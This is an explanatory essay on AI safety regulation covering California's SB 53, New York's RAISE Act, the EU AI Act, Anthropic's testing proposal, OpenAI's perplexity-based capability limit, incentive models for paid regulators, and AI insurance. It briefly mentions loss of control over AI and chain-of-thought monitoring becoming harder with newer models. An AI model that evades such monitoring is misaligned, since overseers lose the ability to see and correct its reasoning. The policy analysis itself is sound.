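A law can compel companies that would ignore a poor grade, but most of the new AI laws require documentation. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

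New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out this duty to achieve a result.

The European Union comes closer to requiring results. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Act doesn't say how low the risk has to be. Under the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk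 and has to justify them.

California's duty to follow a published framework falls somewhere in between, because it lets the state enforce a company's promises. But a developer can drop a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise about adequate safeguards weeks after the law took effect, and the law gave the state no power to hold it to the old one. Such a law also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to use good judgement. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to stop a release.

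An Illinois bill, SB 315, adds third-party audits to the California and New York model. In *AI #170*, thezvi expected it to become law. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but may have no grounds to object if the framework is weak.

A published framework can still matter later, because a court can compare it with the company's own records, as courts did with other public statements in the cases against Meta.

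### Compulsory testing and whom it would cover

Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 for stronger rules. Its proposal, as Quartz describes it, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. The government could delay or block a release, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. President Trump's executive order, by contrast, asks developers to give the government early access voluntarily.

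At least one independent evaluator would have to review each developer's findings, but according to Quartz, the developer would still run the tests. IIHS also sometimes accepts manufacturers' own crash data, but manufacturers must follow its procedure exactly and send video, and IIHS repeats some of the tests. An evaluator who could only review finished results would probably have missed the danger behind the 2026 break-ins, because the developers had no test for it.

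Critics such as Brivael Le Pogam say that such rules protect large incumbents, and Anthropic is one. Anthropic's June thresholds partly address that complaint, since a start-up that earned $400 million and spent $900 million on research would be exempt whatever models it trained. Companies just above the thresholds would still be hurt most. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.5% of a $10 billion one.

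Raising the thresholds would exempt more small companies, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Congress could instead pay for the tests of developers near the threshold. The objection is a good reason to design the rules carefully and to distrust an incumbent's draft of them. It is a weak argument that the tests would fail, because a rule can help Anthropic and still prevent harm.

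### A limit set by how well a model predicts

The number of operations used to train a model and its developer's revenue are easy to check, but they indicate only roughly how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a more direct measure of capability.

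A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower figure. OpenAI measures this on samples of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table gives the figures from Pachocki's essay, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts them into a typical probability for the right token (a geometric average), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

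| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small gains in prediction have come with large gains in what the models can do. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI better. He gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as a sufficient advance. OpenAI found this monitoring harder to do with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea of an agreed level.

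Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that the scores are comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

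The score's failure to capture reasoning is the most damaging gap if the score is used to set a limit. A developer that had reached the agreed level could keep improving its model's reasoning without raising its score, much as the driver's-side rating didn't measure protection on the passenger's side. Developers usually want to look good on capability tests, but a limit would give those close to it a reason to score worse, perhaps by choosing text that is harder to predict.

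Pachocki's proposal gives some support to critics who say that safety is harder to measure than capability. He gave a capability figure to two decimal places, but only an example for safety. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle what the safety milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

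But regulators often use a measure of potential harm to decide when stricter rules apply, even where they can measure safety quite well. Nuclear regulators require tighter security for larger stocks of plutonium because the quantity limits how much damage a thief could do. Capability similarly limits the harm an AI model can do, since a weak model can't do much however badly it behaves. In the engineers' formula for risk, capability helps estimate severity, but probability has to be estimated another way. Deciding whether a developer may go past a capability limit is harder, because somebody has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

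### How to pay the people who check

Governments may not have the staff to make that judgement. One suggestion is to license private regulators, require AI companies to use one, and let the regulators compete. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market mathematically and finds that whether it works depends on how the government pays the regulators.

In the model, each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example this costs 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, whereas a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide whether to cut corners. Suppose that the government pays 1.2 for each company and that companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator. Each regulator's profit is then:

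| How the government pays | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee, withdrawn if an unsafe company gets through | 0.2 | 0 |

Regulators paid a flat fee earn more by doing nothing. A bounty pays them only when they catch a company cutting corners. But a good regulator deters companies from doing that, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator would still collect none. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies stayed unsafe.

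The third arrangement makes good regulation profitable, as long as the fee is larger than the extra cost. Many, but not all, of the simulated regulators then invested in it. When companies had behaved well for a long time, some regulators grew complacent, and unsafe companies could return. Bova and colleagues compare these regulators with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

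In their model, regulators can catch too many unsafe companies. Firms then become cautious even where the danger is small and the public would gain more from speed. With the payment and penalty sizes tested, a detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance between safety and speed.

The remedy also relies on the government finding out which unsafe companies a regulator missed. It could do that for failures that lead to complaints or break-ins. To do it before a catastrophe, the government would have to spot the dangerous company itself, which is the job it was paying the regulators to do. The model has 50 companies that learn by copying their more successful peers, so it is more convincing for a large market than for today's AI industry.

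Even so, it points to a weakness in proposals that let developers hire their own evaluators. Evaluators who are paid whatever happens have an arrangement something like the flat fee, and those known to be strict may also lose customers.

### Insurance without a claims history

An insurer is paid much like a regulator whose fee the government can take back. It collects a premium in advance and loses money if a customer it accepted does harm, so it has a reason to inspect customers and charge careless ones more. It may also pay for research. Insurers gave the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) $600 million between 1999 and 2024, and IIHS (2026) estimates that its crash tests saved 48,352 lives in that time. The estimate assumes that the tests caused the whole rise in good ratings, some of which might have happened anyway, but even a tenth of that number would be many lives for $600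 million.

To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the expected number of claims by their average cost, then adds a margin. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses for a year against their chatbots' mistakes, and four claim $1 million each. Claims average $400 per policy, but with so few of them, the true long-run cost could plausibly be anywhere from about $110 to $1,020. With 400 claims on a million policies, the range would narrow to $360 to $440. AI insurers have far less experience than that, though car insurers have enough. The oldest AI claims also concern models that businesses no longer use.

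Insurers face another problem when their customers share a model. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer should expect to pay $100 million. If their failures are independent, the total will usually fall between $80 million and $120 million. If they all use the same model and one flaw would hit them all together, the expected cost is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

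Some insurers have reacted by excluding AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers sell narrow cover. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's AI product at the start and offers a policy that can pay out if the product's performance later drops. Because Armilla measures the performance it insures, it can offer this cover without a long history of claims.

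Insurance exclusions can affect developers too. A bank that can't insure an AI agent may decide not to use it or ask the developer to cover any losses. Either response gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence of safety, but only about harm that the bank would have to pay for.

Insurers would learn faster if developers had to publish both their incidents and how much people use their models, as Waymo does with its crashes and miles. But reporting won't produce a claims history for catastrophes, and a developer has little reason to insure against damage beyond what it could be made to pay. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism and resumed only when the American government agreed to bear part of the largest losses. The government could make the same offer for AI, but insurers who bear less of the loss have less reason to check how careful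 a developer has been.
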